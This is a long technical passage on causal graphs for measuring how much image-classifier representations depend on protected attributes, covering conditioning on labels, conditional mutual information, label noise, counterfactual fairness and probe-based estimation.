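A predictor has *counterfactual invariance* if it uses only the part of the input that the attribute does not affect. If a network uses the colour of the hair and ignores the face, making the person look male would not change its representation, so the attribute has no effect along the direct path. But the hair pixels still depend on the label, and the label is still correlated with gender through the context.

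The two roles can also occur separately, because one concerns the training images and the other the images used for measurement. If a network learned from correlated data and researchers test it on images where attribute and label are unrelated, the backdoor path is absent and any dependence between F and Z comes through the direct path. If a network learned from balanced data, the attribute did not help it predict the label during training, but its representation will still depend on the attribute in any set of images where attribute and label are correlated.

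Networks that benefit from learning the attribute can still differ in how much they rely on it. Noohdani and colleagues mapped which pixels mattered most to networks trained in the ordinary way. On Waterbirds, the bird scored higher on average than the background. On Dominoes, where each image joins an object to a handwritten digit that is correlated with its class, the digit scored higher than the object. They attribute this to networks attending to whichever part makes the label easier to predict across the whole dataset.

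### Other uses of "backdoor path"

In many papers on image classifiers, the backdoor path connects the image to the label, not the attribute to the representation. In *Generative Interventions for Causal Learning*, Mao, Cha and colleagues (2020) study the effect of the image on the label, P(Y | do(X)). In their graph, a hidden context affects both the label and nuisance features such as the background. *Casual Inference via Style Bias Deconfounding for Domain Generalization* (2025) has a shorter path, in which an image's style affects both the image and its label. *CouCE* (2026), a method for training networks to judge how similar two images are, deals with a representation but also treats the image as the cause.

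| | Supposed cause and effect | Backdoor path | How to block or remove it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seo and colleagues | attribute, representation | attribute ← context → label → image → representation | condition on the label |
| Mao and colleagues | image, label | image ← background ← context → label | generate images with altered backgrounds |
| *Casual Inference via Style Bias Deconfounding for Domain Generalization* | image, label | image ← style → label | average over styles |
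| *CouCE* | image, representation | image ← background → spurious features → representation | average over backgrounds |

Kumar, Deshpande and Sharma (2023), in *Causal Effect Regularization*, use backdoor adjustment for another purpose, to estimate the effect of an attribute on the label. Conditioning on the label is a remedy only when the label is not the outcome under study, so a method from one of these papers does not necessarily apply to another, even if both mention a backdoor path.

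### Conditioning on the label

In Seo and colleagues' graph, Y meets both conditions of the backdoor criterion because it is not an effect of Z and it blocks the only path that begins with an arrow into Z. Y is also not a common effect of other variables, so conditioning on it opens no new path. Conditioning on the context C would work just as well, but datasets rarely record C, whereas every training image has a label.

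This analysis depends on the graph being correct. If gender affected hair colour, Y would be an effect of Z. *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (2025) explains that if the attribute and the image were both causes of the label, conditioning on the label could create a false association between them.

If the graph is right, the effect of the attribute on the representation is

P(F | do(Z = z)) = Σ_y P(F | Z = z, Y = y) · P(Y = y).

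In the toy dataset, take a network whose representation is simply the correct label, F = Y. Among images with Z = 1, F is 1 in 90% of cases, and among images with Z = 0, it is 1 in 10%. That looks like a large effect. But for either value of Z, the formula gives

P(F = 1 | do(Z = z)) = 0 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.5 = 0.5,

so the attribute has no effect. If the representation copies the attribute instead, F = Z, the probability is 1 under do(Z = 1) and 0 under do(Z = 0). The whole difference remains after the adjustment.

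The formula requires images from all four groups. When every image follows the correlation, no image has Z = 1 and Y = 0, so P(F | Z = 1, Y = 0) is unknown. No analysis of the existing images can then separate the direct path from the backdoor path.

### Seven patterns and one filter

Reimers, Runge and Denzler (2020), in *Determining the Relevance of Features for Deep Neural Networks*, had already used this idea to find out which features a classifier uses. They relied on Reichenbach's common cause principle, under which two variables are dependent only if one causes the other or something else causes both. The prediction cannot cause a feature of the image because it comes later, and in their graph the only possible common cause is the true class. So if the feature and the prediction are still dependent among images of the same class, the feature must be affecting the prediction.

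They tried this on a problem with a known answer. Each image showed either a box or a cross, with a little random noise in every pixel. Seven six-pixel patterns appeared in every box and in no cross, so any one of them was enough to tell the classes apart. The network had a single filter the size of one pattern, so it could use only one, and the researchers could look at the filter to see which.

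Across all the images, each of the seven patterns accounted for at least 97.8% of the variance in the network's output, so ordinary correlation did not help identify the one that matched the filter. After conditioning on the class, only that pattern had a statistically significant association with the output. The p-values for the other six ranged from 0.38 to 0.98.

The noise makes this possible because each pattern is slightly stronger in some boxes than in others, and the output follows the variation in only one pattern. For the same reason, the method needs a protected attribute to vary among images with the same label.

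### From the graph to a measure

Seo and colleagues turn the argument into a number. Their measure of bias, which they call Cobias, is the conditional mutual information between representation and attribute:

I(F;Z|Y) = I(F;Z,Y) − I(F;Y).

I(F;Z,Y) is the information that F carries about the attribute and the label together. Subtracting I(F;Y), the information that F carries about the label alone, leaves the information that F carries about the attribute once the label is known. This difference is zero if the network ignores the attribute and the graph is right.

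Their experiment with refitting the last layer led them to apply the measure to F and not to the prediction. The choice makes the test stricter. The last layer sees only F, so the prediction cannot contain more information about the attribute than F does:

I(Ŷ;Z|Y) ≤ I(F;Z|Y).

A representation with a score of zero therefore satisfies equalised odds with any last layer. Veitch and colleagues derive the same condition by starting from the predictor. They prove that if the label causes the input, any predictor that ignores the attribute must be independent of it given the label. Their proof also covers correlations that come from selection, for example when collectors kept some combinations of attribute and label more often than others. For some other graphs, the same reasoning gives independence without conditioning on the label, which is demographic parity.

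### Four representations of the toy dataset

In the toy dataset, the attribute has one bit of uncertainty, and knowing the label leaves 0.47 bits. The label therefore carries 0.53 bits about the attribute. With these figures, we can score several representations exactly:

| Representation | I(F;Z) | I(F;Z\|Y) |
|---|---|---|
| F = Y (attribute ignored) | 0.53 bits | 0 |
| F = Z (pure shortcut) | 1 bit | 0.47 bits |
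| F = both Y and Z | 1 bit | 0.47 bits |
| F = whether Y and Z match | 0 | 0.47 bits |

A network that ignores the attribute has a plain mutual information of 0.53 bits, all of it from the backdoor path. This figure rises with the network's accuracy. A representation that ignored the attribute and matched the label only 75% of the time would have an I(F;Z) of 0.12 bits. Using plain mutual information to measure bias would therefore make the more accurate network appear more biased, even though the conditional measure is zero for both.

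I(F;Z|Y) measures what the features encode about the attribute beyond what the label already gives. It is the same for a representation that encodes only the attribute (F = Z) and one that encodes both the label and the attribute, although the two could lead to very different classifiers. The last layer can use only the attribute in the first case, but in the second it can use the label and ignore the attribute. A high score therefore does not show that the classifier uses the attribute. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) reports that on CelebA a small model could predict the attribute from the features almost equally well whether the training data were correlated or balanced.

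The last row shows a network that records only whether an image follows the correlation. For either value of the attribute, 90% of images do, so F alone gives no information about Z, but F and the label together determine Z completely. Seo and colleagues draw their measure as a Venn diagram, in which I(F;Z|Y) is what remains of I(F;Z) after removing the part shared with the label. Here that shared part would have to be −0.47 bits, so the diagram is only a rough guide.

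Even the adjustment formula misses the attribute's influence in this case. The probability that F is 1 is 0.5 under both do(Z = 0) and do(Z = 1), because the effects for the two labels cancel. Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues (2012) use the same kind of example in *Quantifying causal influences* to argue against measuring causal strength by average effects. Conditional mutual information avoids the problem by measuring the dependence within each label before averaging.

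### A ceiling that falls as the correlation strengthens

Conditional mutual information also has a drawback. It equals H(Z|Y) − H(Z|F,Y), so no representation can score above H(Z|Y), which is small when the label nearly determines the attribute. The table shows the effect of varying only the strength of the correlation in the toy dataset.

| Images where Z matches Y | I(F;Z) if F = Y | I(F;Z\|Y) if F = Z |
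|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 1 bit |
| 75% | 0.19 bits | 0.81 bits |
| 90% | 0.53 bits | 0.47 bits |
| 95% | 0.71 bits | 0.29 bits |
| 99% | 0.92 bits | 0.08 bits |
| 100% | 1 bit | 0 |

Every row of the last column gives the score for the same network, which copies the attribute and records nothing else. The score falls from 1 bit to 0.08 bits as the correlation rises to 99%, even though a stronger correlation makes the shortcut more useful for predicting the label. Plain mutual information errs in the opposite direction, since at 99% correlation it is 0.92 bits for a network that ignores the attribute.

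Scores from different datasets are therefore not directly comparable. From the group counts given earlier, the ceiling is 0.90 bits for gender and hair colour in the CelebA training set but only 0.29 bits in the Waterbirds training set. The CelebA ceiling is high because most of the images show people who aren't blond, and about half of those people are men. A score of 0.25 bits would be 28% of the maximum on CelebA and 87% on Waterbirds.

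Dividing by the ceiling, H(Z|Y), would put scores on a common scale, but the result would be unreliable when the ceiling is near zero and depends on a handful of minority images. The ceiling depends on the images used for measurement, not on the network, so researchers who have enough minority images can measure on a set with four equal groups, where the ceiling is 1 bit.

Janzing and colleagues prove that conditional mutual information underestimates the strength of a cause that is correlated with another cause. Their alternative is to imagine cutting the arrow from the cause and feeding in values drawn at random from the whole dataset. If we treat the direct path from attribute to representation as a single arrow, the distribution after the cut is

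P_cut(F | Y = y) = Σ_z P(F | Y = y, Z = z) · P(Z = z),

and the strength of the arrow is

I(F;Z|Y) + D[P(F|Y) ‖ P_cut(F|Y)].

D is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero only if they are the same. For the pure shortcut, the correction is 0.53 bits at 90% correlation and 0.92 bits at 99%, which brings the total to 1 bit in both cases. For the network that ignores the attribute, both the correction and the total are zero.

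In theory, this solves the problem of the ceiling. But the calculation depends on how F behaves in the minority groups, which make up only 10 of every 1,000 images at 99% correlation. At 100% correlation, the dataset has no minority-group images from which to estimate that behavior.

### What a score of zero can miss

If the graph is right, a score above zero means that the attribute affects the representation, but the attribute can also affect the representation when the score is zero. Fawkes and Evans (2023), in *Results on Counterfactual Invariance*, give a coin-toss example that is easy to adapt to images. Suppose half of all photographs are lit from the left, regardless of label and attribute. Let F be 1 if Z is 1 and the light comes from the left, or if Z is 0 and the light comes from the right, and 0 otherwise.

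Among images with the same label, F then equals 1 for half of the images with each attribute value, so I(F;Z|Y) is zero. Yet changing the attribute in any single photograph would change F. Fawkes and Evans prove more generally that no set of independence conditions limits how often changing the attribute would change a yes-or-no output.

For the same reason, Veitch and colleagues describe their own condition as necessary but not sufficient for counterfactual invariance. Independence constrains the distribution of outputs over many images, which doesn't guarantee that the output for each image would stay the same if the attribute changed. There is no obvious reason for ordinary training to produce such an exact balance, but a penalty that rewards a low score might encourage it.

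### The theorem of Reimers and colleagues

Reimers, Bodesheim and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional Adversarial Debiasing*, also argue for independence given the label, but from a slightly different graph. They assume that the image contains a signal that fully determines the label. This signal plays the part of the true class D, and the arrows are:

- D → Y: the labelling process works from the signal.
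- D → X and Z → X: the signal and the attribute both affect the image.
- D → Z: the signal affects the attribute, but only in the training data.

When the classifier is in use, Z is independent of both D and Y. There is no separate context, because data collection itself creates the arrow from D to Z. Reimers and colleagues defend the arrow's direction with a dataset of cats and dogs in which fur colour is the irrelevant attribute. People who collect such a dataset want pictures of cats and dogs, so they will accept an imbalance in fur colour, but they would not badly distort the ratio of cats to dogs to correct it.

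One of the paper's examples is a system that warns drivers about aquaplaning. Driving on a flooded road is dangerous, so pictures of flooded roads come from a special test site, while pictures of safe roads come from anywhere. The background then predicts the label in training but not on a real journey. An earlier version of the paper also gives a skin cancer example, in which dermatologists sometimes draw a scale next to a lesion they suspect is malignant.

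The theorem concerns an ideal classifier, which recovers the signal from every image and always gives the correct label. In the training data, its output is independent of the attribute given the label, but not independent of the attribute overall. Reimers and colleagues prove this for the case where all the relationships are linear:

1. Split the attribute into a part that comes from the signal and a part N that is independent of it: Z = α₁D + α₂N.
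2. Let the label be a multiple of the signal: Y = ζD.
3. The ideal classifier recovers D from the image and computes the label, so its output is F = ζD.
4. The covariance of the output with the attribute is Cov(F,Z) = ζα₁Var(D). This is zero only if the signal never varies, the label does not depend on it or the training data are unbiased.
5. To condition on the label, subtract the part of the covariance that the label accounts for: Cov(F,Z) − Cov(F,Y) · Cov(Y,Z) / Var(Y).
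6. Substituting gives ζα₁Var(D) − ζ²Var(D) · ζα₁Var(D) / (ζ²Var(D)) = 0.

The proof treats zero covariance as independence, which is correct for normally distributed variables but not in general. However, the conclusion doesn't need linearity. An ideal classifier's output is the label itself, which never varies among images with the same label but is statistically dependent on the attribute across all images.

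The theorem matters for training because many methods penalise any dependence between F and Z. The ideal classifier would incur that penalty, and the only ways to reduce it would make the classifier worse. In the toy dataset, any yes-or-no output that ignores the attribute satisfies

P(F = 1 | Z = 1) − P(F = 1 | Z = 0) = 0.8 · [P(F = 1 | Y = 1) − P(F = 1 | Y = 0)].

The left side is the dependence on the attribute, and the bracket on the right measures how well the output separates the two labels. If either is zero, so is the other. A classifier that used the attribute to cancel the dependence could do better than guessing, but its accuracy on the training data could not exceed 60%. It would also have to treat images with the same label differently according to the attribute. Veitch and colleagues note that the two kinds of independence are generally incompatible.

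The theorem applies only when every image contains enough evidence to identify the label. In the earlier example where the evidence pointed to the right label three times out of four, the classifier with the lowest training error copied the attribute, which would give it a conditional score of 0.47 bits. Forcing that score to zero would lower accuracy on the training data from 90% to at most 75%, but would raise accuracy from 50% to 75% on images where the attribute and label are unrelated. Seo and colleagues' graph covers this case, because blocking the backdoor path does not require the classifier to be perfect.

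Reimers and colleagues exclude problems in which the attribute also influences the label when the system is in use. Their example is a program that predicts absence from work. It should ignore pregnancy, but pregnancy makes some women more likely to be absent, so sex affects the outcome and not just the sample. They add that many algorithmic fairness problems are of this kind. A program that predicted every absence correctly would have a conditional score of zero, yet it would predict every absence due to pregnancy.

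## Causal graphs in which conditioning on the label fails

Seo and colleagues' graph has only one source of correlation between the attribute and the label, and it treats the label as correct. Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks*, start from a more cautious graph for medical images. It separates the true class D from the recorded label Y and divides the image into two parts. For a photograph of a skin lesion, the lesion itself shows the disease, and the surrounding skin shows the attribute. The basic arrows are:

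- D → disease features
- Z → attribute features
- D → Y

A dataset with only these arrows is unbiased, because the attribute features add nothing to the prediction of Y once we know the disease features. Jones and colleagues describe three ways a dataset can depart from this. Groups may differ in how common the disease is, how it looks, or how annotators label it.

### Three sources of bias

A *prevalence disparity* is a path between Z and D. *No Fair Lunch* (Jones, Castro and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of predicting biopsy results from pictures of skin lesions when racial groups have unequal access to dermatologists. Only patients who reach a clinic enter the dataset, so race and disease can be correlated in the dataset even if they are unrelated in the population. If the labels are correct, conditioning on Y works, as it does in Seo and colleagues' graph.

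A *presentation disparity* is an arrow from Z to the disease features. In an ultrasound example from *No Fair Lunch*, Z is where patients live, and patients in different places are referred for scans at different stages of the disease. Conditioning on Y can't block this path, because the path doesn't pass through Y.

Suppose a network's feature F records only whether the damage is extensive. The damage is extensive in 90% of patients with the disease in one place, 60% in the other and no healthy patients in either. If the two places have equal numbers of patients and half of each are ill, I(F;Z|Y) is about 0.05 bits, where Z is the location and Y is the disease label. The score is correct, because location does affect F. But the network looks only at diseased tissue and doesn't recognise the location from other signs, such as marks left by the scanner.

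An *annotation disparity* is an arrow from Z to Y. *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (Jones and Glocker, 2025) gives an example in which a language model extracts disease labels from radiology reports, and label quality depends on the report's language. Y is then a common effect of D and Z, and conditioning on it opens the path Z → Y ← D → X → F. A network that ignores the attribute can therefore have a conditional score above zero.

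### Missed cases in one group

Suppose that D and Z are independent and each is evenly split. All the labels are correct for the group with Z = 0, but annotators miss 40% of the positive cases in the group with Z = 1. Every 1,000 images then contain:

| | Healthy, labelled 0 | Ill, labelled 0 | Ill, labelled 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z = 0 | 250 | 0 | 250 |
| Z = 1 | 250 | 100 | 150 |

A network that records only the true class has F = D. Half of each group is ill, so F carries no information about the attribute, and I(F;Z) = 0.

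Conditioning on the label changes this. The 400 images labelled 1 all have F = 1, so they contribute nothing. Among the 600 images labelled 0, F is 1 for the 100 missed cases, and all of them have Z = 1. The uncertainty about F in these 600 images is 0.650 bits, and it falls to 0.503 bits once we know Z. The conditional score is therefore

I(F;Z|Y) = 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × (0.650 − 0.503) ≈ 0.09 bits.

The measure can also fail to detect real bias. If the annotators missed the mildest cases, a network could learn to reproduce every label by treating mild disease as healthy only in the group with Z = 1. Then F = Y, so the network's conditional score is zero. Plain mutual information ranks the two networks correctly, giving 0.03 bits for the one that copies the annotators' bias and zero for the one that records the disease.

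A network can copy a biased labelling policy only if it can tell the groups apart. Jones and Glocker express this by splitting the prediction into one part for each group:

P(Y|X) = Σ_z P(Y|X, Z = z) · P(Z = z|X).

The network can apply a separate rule to each group if the image reveals group membership, and otherwise has to use the same mixture of the rules for everyone.

They tested this on 11 combinations of medical dataset and attribute, by randomly changing 25% of the positive labels in one group to negative. For each combination, they trained ten networks on the altered labels and ten on the original labels, then tested all twenty on original labels. They also measured how well a network could predict the attribute, using AUROC, the probability that it scores a random member of one group higher than a random member of the other. AUROC ranged from 0.64 for sex in retinal images to 0.99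 for sex in chest X-rays.

The altered labels caused no statistically significant loss of accuracy where the AUROC for predicting the attribute was below 0.9. Above 0.9, accuracy fell more for the mislabelled group as the attribute became easier to predict. All six combinations above 0.9 were chest X-rays and all five below it were skin or retinal images, so other differences between these datasets may explain part of the pattern.

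### Random errors and coarse labels

Even if label errors are equally common in both groups, conditioning on Y leaves the backdoor path through D partly open when prevalence differs between the groups, because Y is an imperfect record of D. If D and Z are independent, such errors do no harm, since Y depends only on D and is therefore also independent of Z.

In the toy dataset, D equals Z in 90% of the images. Suppose that a share of the labels is wrong, at random and at the same rate everywhere:

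| Wrong labels | I(F;Z\|Y) if F = D (attribute ignored) | I(F;Z\|Y) if F = Z (pure shortcut) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0.47 bits |
| 1% | 0.02 bits | 0.49 bits |
| 5% | 0.12 bits | 0.58 bits |
| 10% | 0.21 bits | 0.68 bits |
| 50% | 0.53 bits | 1 bit |

With 50% of the labels wrong, Y is pure noise and conditioning on it achieves nothing. The scores are then the plain mutual information.

Error rates of a few per cent are realistic. The two people who relabelled 1,000 CelebA images disagreed about blond hair on 101 of them, as we would expect if each independently mislabelled about 5%. At that rate, a network that ignores the attribute in the toy dataset would score a fifth as much as one that copies it. A small positive score on real data is therefore weak evidence that a network relies on the attribute.

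Coarse labels have a similar effect. Jones and colleagues combine all the diseases in a dataset into one positive label for their experiments. Suppose half of each group is ill with one of two diseases, and the first disease accounts for 75% of the cases in one group and 25% in the other. A network that distinguishes the diseases would have a conditional score of about 0.09 bits even if it ignored the attribute, because the label "ill" does not specify the disease.

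More accurate and detailed labels would reduce both problems but can introduce selection bias. *No Fair Lunch* gives biopsy as its example of a confirmed diagnosis, yet *Causality matters in medical imaging* (2019) warns that a dataset with biopsy labels is not representative of skin lesions in general, because selection for the study depends on the case.

### When the image causes the label

In the graphs so far, the disease affects how the image looks. But some labels are judgements that an annotator makes from the image, such as whether a face looks friendly. In these cases, the image causes the label. Kumar and colleagues consider this structure common, because people or programs label many datasets using the input alone.

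Veitch and colleagues prove that it matters whether the label causes the input or the input causes the label. In their examples, which come from text, a film reviewer's star rating causes the words of the review, whereas the words of a product review cause readers to vote it helpful or not.

Let X⊥ be the part of the input that the attribute Z does not affect. A predictor that ignores Z depends only on X⊥, so if X⊥ is independent of Z, the predictor is too. We can use the rules for open and closed paths to determine which kind of independence to expect. In the table, C is a common cause of Z and the label, and S is *selection*, meaning that whether an example enters the dataset depends on both Z and the label.

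| Direction | Source of the correlation | Path from X⊥ to Z | A predictor that ignores Z is independent of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| label causes input | common cause | X⊥ ← Y ← C → Z | given the label |
| label causes input | selection | X⊥ ← Y → S ← Z | given the label |
| input causes label | common cause | X⊥ → Y ← C → Z | without conditioning |
| input causes label | selection | X⊥ → Y → S ← Z | given the label |

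With selection, the dataset contains only examples that passed the filter, so we have already conditioned on S. This opens the path through S, and conditioning on Y closes it again.

When the input causes the label Y, and Y shares a common cause with the protected attribute, Y is a collider on the path between the input and the attribute. That path is closed until we condition on Y. For example, hair colour might be equally distributed among men and women on two websites, but one site has more pictures of women and its annotators are quicker to call hair blond. A classifier that looks only at hair would call equal shares of men and women blond. But among images labelled "blond", doubtful shades come mostly from the lenient site, and so mostly from pictures of women. Conditioning on the label therefore makes the classifier's predictions differ by gender, as if it used gender.

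The last row of the table also requires the association to be *purely spurious*, meaning that the rest of the input carries no further information about the label once Z and X⊥ are known. Otherwise the attribute could affect the label through the input, which would make Y a common effect of Z and X⊥.

Veitch and colleagues tested the practical consequences by training the language model BERT on product reviews. In one experiment, the label was whether the product was clothing, which affects what reviewers write, and the attribute was whether the review was positive or negative. Penalizing dependence between the prediction and the attribute given the label made predictions less sensitive to swapping positive and negative adjectives, while penalizing it without conditioning on the label made them more sensitive. Although the experiment used text rather than images, it shows that enforcing the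 wrong kind of independence can make a model worse.

The theorem also assumes that X⊥ has no other connection with the attribute. A third attribute G, such as hair length, can open another path if it shares a cause with Z.

### From group statistics to individual images

A predictor can satisfy the right kind of independence and still use the attribute, so Anthis and Veitch (2023) ask when independence is equivalent to ignoring the attribute. In *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness*, they use the term *counterfactual fairness* for counterfactual invariance to a protected attribute.

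They find an equivalence in three situations:

- *Measurement error.* The attribute affects the recorded label but not the true class. For example, police may record more of the crimes committed by one race, although both races commit crimes equally often. Counterfactual fairness is then equivalent to demographic parity.
- *Selection on the label.* Both the attribute and the label affect who enters the dataset. For example, people with a disease and people with more money may both be more likely to have laboratory tests. Counterfactual fairness is then equivalent to equalised odds.
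- *Selection on the predictors.* Who enters the dataset depends on the attribute and on the inputs that cause the label. For example, a bank has data only on people who chose to use it, and their choice depends on their finances and on the attribute. Counterfactual fairness is then equivalent to *calibration*, which requires people with the same prediction to have the same chance of a positive label in each group.

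The measurement error case matches the example of missed diagnoses, where I(F;Z) gave the right answer and I(F;Z|Y) did not.

Anthis and Veitch obtain an equivalence by assuming that the association is purely spurious, that no effects exactly cancel out, and that the attribute has no common cause with the other variables. The lighting example in the previous section is an exception because its effects exactly cancel out. Seo and colleagues' graph has a common cause, the context C, so the equivalence does not directly apply to it.

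Anthis and Veitch checked the result on the Adult income dataset, a table of personal records, to which they added an artificial attribute and one bias at a time. They then built a counterfactually fair predictor and measured how far it was from meeting each group criterion:

| Bias added | Demographic parity gap | Equalised odds gap | Calibration gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement error | 0.0005 | 0.0906 | 0.8158 |
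| Selection on the label | 0.1321 | 0.0021 | 0.2225 |
| Selection on the predictors | 0.1428 | 0.0789 | 0.0040 |

In each case, the gap is close to zero only under the criterion that matches the bias. An auditor who used a different criterion would find a gap even though the predictor would treat each person the same if their attribute were different.

Real datasets may have several biases at once. If annotators missed 40% of the positive cases with Z = 1 in the toy dataset, a network that recorded only the true class would have an I(F;Z) of 0.53 bits and an I(F;Z|Y) of 0.39 bits, so neither measure would show that the network ignores the attribute.

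We can't always tell from the data which graph is right. Jones and Glocker argue that, for any training dataset, one can construct opposing causal models that fit it equally well. Suppose X-rays with a certain shadow are usually labeled positive in one group but less often in the other. Annotators may be missing cases in the second group, or the shadow may have a harmless cause there. Conditioning on the true class could distinguish these explanations, but that requires better labels for at least some images.

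### When the attribute is a legitimate cause

Knowing the right graph isn't enough to decide whether a classifier should ignore the attribute. *No Fair Lunch* pairs each unfair example with a fair one that has an equivalent structure. Age is a recognised risk factor for Alzheimer's disease, so the path from age to the disease is real and will remain when doctors use the classifier.

Suppose a pattern on a brain scan is ten times as common in people with the disease as in people without it. If 2% of one age group and 30% of another have the disease, the chance that someone with the pattern has it is 17% in the first group and 81% in the second. A classifier that gave people with the pattern the same probability in both groups would be wrong for at least one group. A positive I(F;Z|Y) would not be a fault here, because a good classifier needs to take age into account.

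Because Y is an effect of Z in this graph, I(F;Z|Y) leaves out the part of the attribute's effect that runs through the disease.

The attribute can also legitimately affect how a disease looks. Breast cancer can appear differently in men and women because of natural differences in tissue density, so an accurate classifier may need a different rule for each sex.

Jones and colleagues suggest imagining an unbiased setting where the classifier might be used and asking whether the path from the attribute would still exist there. The link between age and Alzheimer's disease would remain, but a link created by unequal access to clinics would not. They call this a simplistic guide and add that the decision requires medical and ethical knowledge. The guide is hardest to apply when a real difference in disease has an unjust cause, because the difference may persist long after people agree that it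 is unjust.

Kumar and colleagues estimate how much changing an attribute would change the label, then train the classifier so that its prediction changes by the same amount. This way, they avoid sorting attributes into legitimate and spurious ones. An attribute with no effect on the label should then have no effect on the prediction. This works for age and Alzheimer's disease, but if annotators treat the groups differently, the attribute affects the recorded label, and the method would preserve their bias.

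### Whether race and sex can be causes

All these graphs treat the attribute as something an intervention could change while the other arrows stayed the same. Some statisticians reject this for race and sex, on the principle of "no causation without manipulation". *Potential Outcome and Directed Acyclic Graph Approaches to Causality* (2019) contrasts this view with that of Judea Pearl, who developed much of the theory of causal graphs and sees no difficulty in defining the effect of something nobody can manipulate.

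Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, raise a different objection, which Pearl's answer does not meet. They distinguish the causes of a thing from the parts that make it what it is. A thrown rock causes a window to break, but hydrogen and oxygen do not cause water in this sense, because water consists of them. They argue that many supposed effects of sex, such as the expectation that men study mathematics, are part of what sex means as a social category.

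Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's main example is graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s, where 44% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants were admitted. The gap vanished within departments, because women applied more often to competitive ones. The usual graph has a direct arrow from sex to admission and another path through choice of department. Separating the two requires imagining that women choose different departments while "sex" keeps its meaning. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann deny that the meaning would stay the same, because such patterns are part of what makes up the category.

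One reply is to study the perception of race or sex instead. *Identifying Causes of Test Unfairness* (2026) attributes this approach to Greiner and Rubin (2011) and gives the example of changing the name on a résumé. *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (2025) objects that the same problem remains, because changing how an employer perceives someone's race may also change how they perceive that person's education. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) adds that researchers still have to say what the category is before they can study its perception.

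Sen and Wasow (2016) offer another reply. They treat race as a "bundle of sticks", a collection of features such as name, neighbourhood and skin colour, and study the features that researchers can change. The resulting experiments are well defined, but each measures the effect of a feature, not of race as a whole.

Leavitt (2026), in *Which Effect of Race?*, argues that both sides wrongly assume that a causal effect must hold everything else equal. Suppose that a prosecutor reads a file that states a person's race, z, and other details, v. If y is the prosecutor's response, an effect of race is any difference

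y(1, v) − y(0, v′).

Setting v = v′ holds everything else equal. Letting the details differ as they typically do between the groups gives another, equally well-defined effect. Leavitt reanalysed an experiment on whether Hispanic voters prefer a Hispanic candidate. The all-else-equal effect was indistinguishable from zero, while the effect with associated traits allowed to vary was positive. Leavitt argues that the choice between these effects depends on the question, so a study that reports "the effect of race" without specifying v and v′ is incomplete.

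For image classifiers, the easiest way to define the intervention clearly is to let Z stand for visible characteristics. *Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness* (2019) lists racial appearance, including skin colour, hair texture and the shape of the nose and lips, as a dimension of race separate from how people identify themselves. The "Male" label in CelebA already records how a face looked to an annotator. do(Z = z) then means changing certain features of the picture rather than the person's life.

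Under the narrower reading, researchers don't have to imagine the person's life as a member of another group, but they still have to decide which features to change. They could alter a face and keep the hair length, or change both because hair length helps people recognise gender. The two edits measure different effects, much like Leavitt's two versions of v. The choice is harder for chest X-rays. In Jones and Glocker's tests, networks predicted whether a patient was white with an AUROC of about 0.94 to 0.95, but that result doesn't show which features to change.

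## Measuring how much a representation depends on the attribute

In the toy dataset, F was one or two yes-or-no values, so we could calculate every score exactly. A real representation has hundreds or thousands of numbers, and hardly any two images share the same F. We can't count how often each value of F occurs with each attribute value, so we have to estimate the dependence. We can train a small model to predict the attribute from F, or train a network to estimate the mutual information between the two.

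### Probes

A *probe* is a small model that predicts Z from F. Researchers freeze the image classifier, compute F for every image, train the probe on some of the images and score it on the rest. They often report the probe's AUROC, which is 0.5 for random guessing.

The test images should show different people from the training images. CelebA has about 20 photographs per person, so a probe trained and tested on the same people could score well by recognising them. In *TEMPER*, a study of the representations that face recognition systems store, Öztürk, Krivokuća Hahn and colleagues (2026) point out that an attacker who has a labelled representation of someone can find the attribute of a new representation of the same person by matching the two.

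A linear probe predicts the attribute from a weighted sum of the numbers in F. The last layer of a classifier also uses weighted sums, so a linear probe finds the kind of information that the last layer could use directly. *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph et al., 2023) proves that no linear probe beats a constant guess if and only if the mean of F is the same in every attribute group. The proof that equal means make every linear probe fail is short. The usual loss functions are convex, so replacing each F with the mean of its group would not raise a linear probe's average loss. If the group means are equal, this replacement makes all the inputs identical, and the probe can do no better than a constant guess.

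A feature can have the same mean for men and women and still depend on gender. Suppose that it is close to zero for women and either strongly positive or strongly negative for men, equally often. A linear probe fails because the means are equal, but the feature's absolute value is enough to determine gender. A nonlinear probe, typically a network with one or two hidden layers, could find this pattern.

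Even a nonlinear probe can miss attribute information that is present in the representation if it has too few training images or an unsuitable design. Öztürk and colleagues report that the classifier used to remove an attribute during training can do no better than chance, while a new classifier trained afterwards on the same representation still predicts the attribute. They therefore train four families of classifiers and report the most successful.

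A successful probe, by contrast, puts a lower limit on the mutual information. If the probe outputs probabilities, its *cross-entropy* is the average of −log₂ of the probability that it gave to the correct attribute. This is never less than the uncertainty that remains once F is known, apart from sampling error, so

I(F;Z) ≥ H(Z) − cross-entropy.

For an evenly split attribute, a probe with a cross-entropy of 0.6 bits on new images shows that F carries at least 0.4 bits. If the probe also receives the label as an input, the same argument gives

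I(F;Z|Y) ≥ H(Z|Y) − cross-entropy of the probe that sees F and Y.

### Estimating mutual information with a network

Seo and colleagues instead used the *mutual information neural estimator* (MINE), which Belghazi, Baratin and colleagues introduced in *Mutual Information Neural Estimation* (2018). MINE compares real pairs of F and Z with shuffled pairs, in which Z comes from another image. If F and Z are independent, the two sets of pairs look alike. The easier the sets are to tell apart, the higher the mutual information.

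A network T gives each pair a score. Whatever the scores are,

I(F;Z) ≥ (average of T over real pairs) − log(average of e^T over shuffled pairs).

This is the *Donsker–Varadhan bound*. Training raises the right-hand side in four repeated steps:

1. Take a batch of images with their representations and attributes.
2. Shuffle the attributes among the images.
3. Compute the right-hand side from the real and shuffled pairs.
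4. Adjust the weights of T to increase it.

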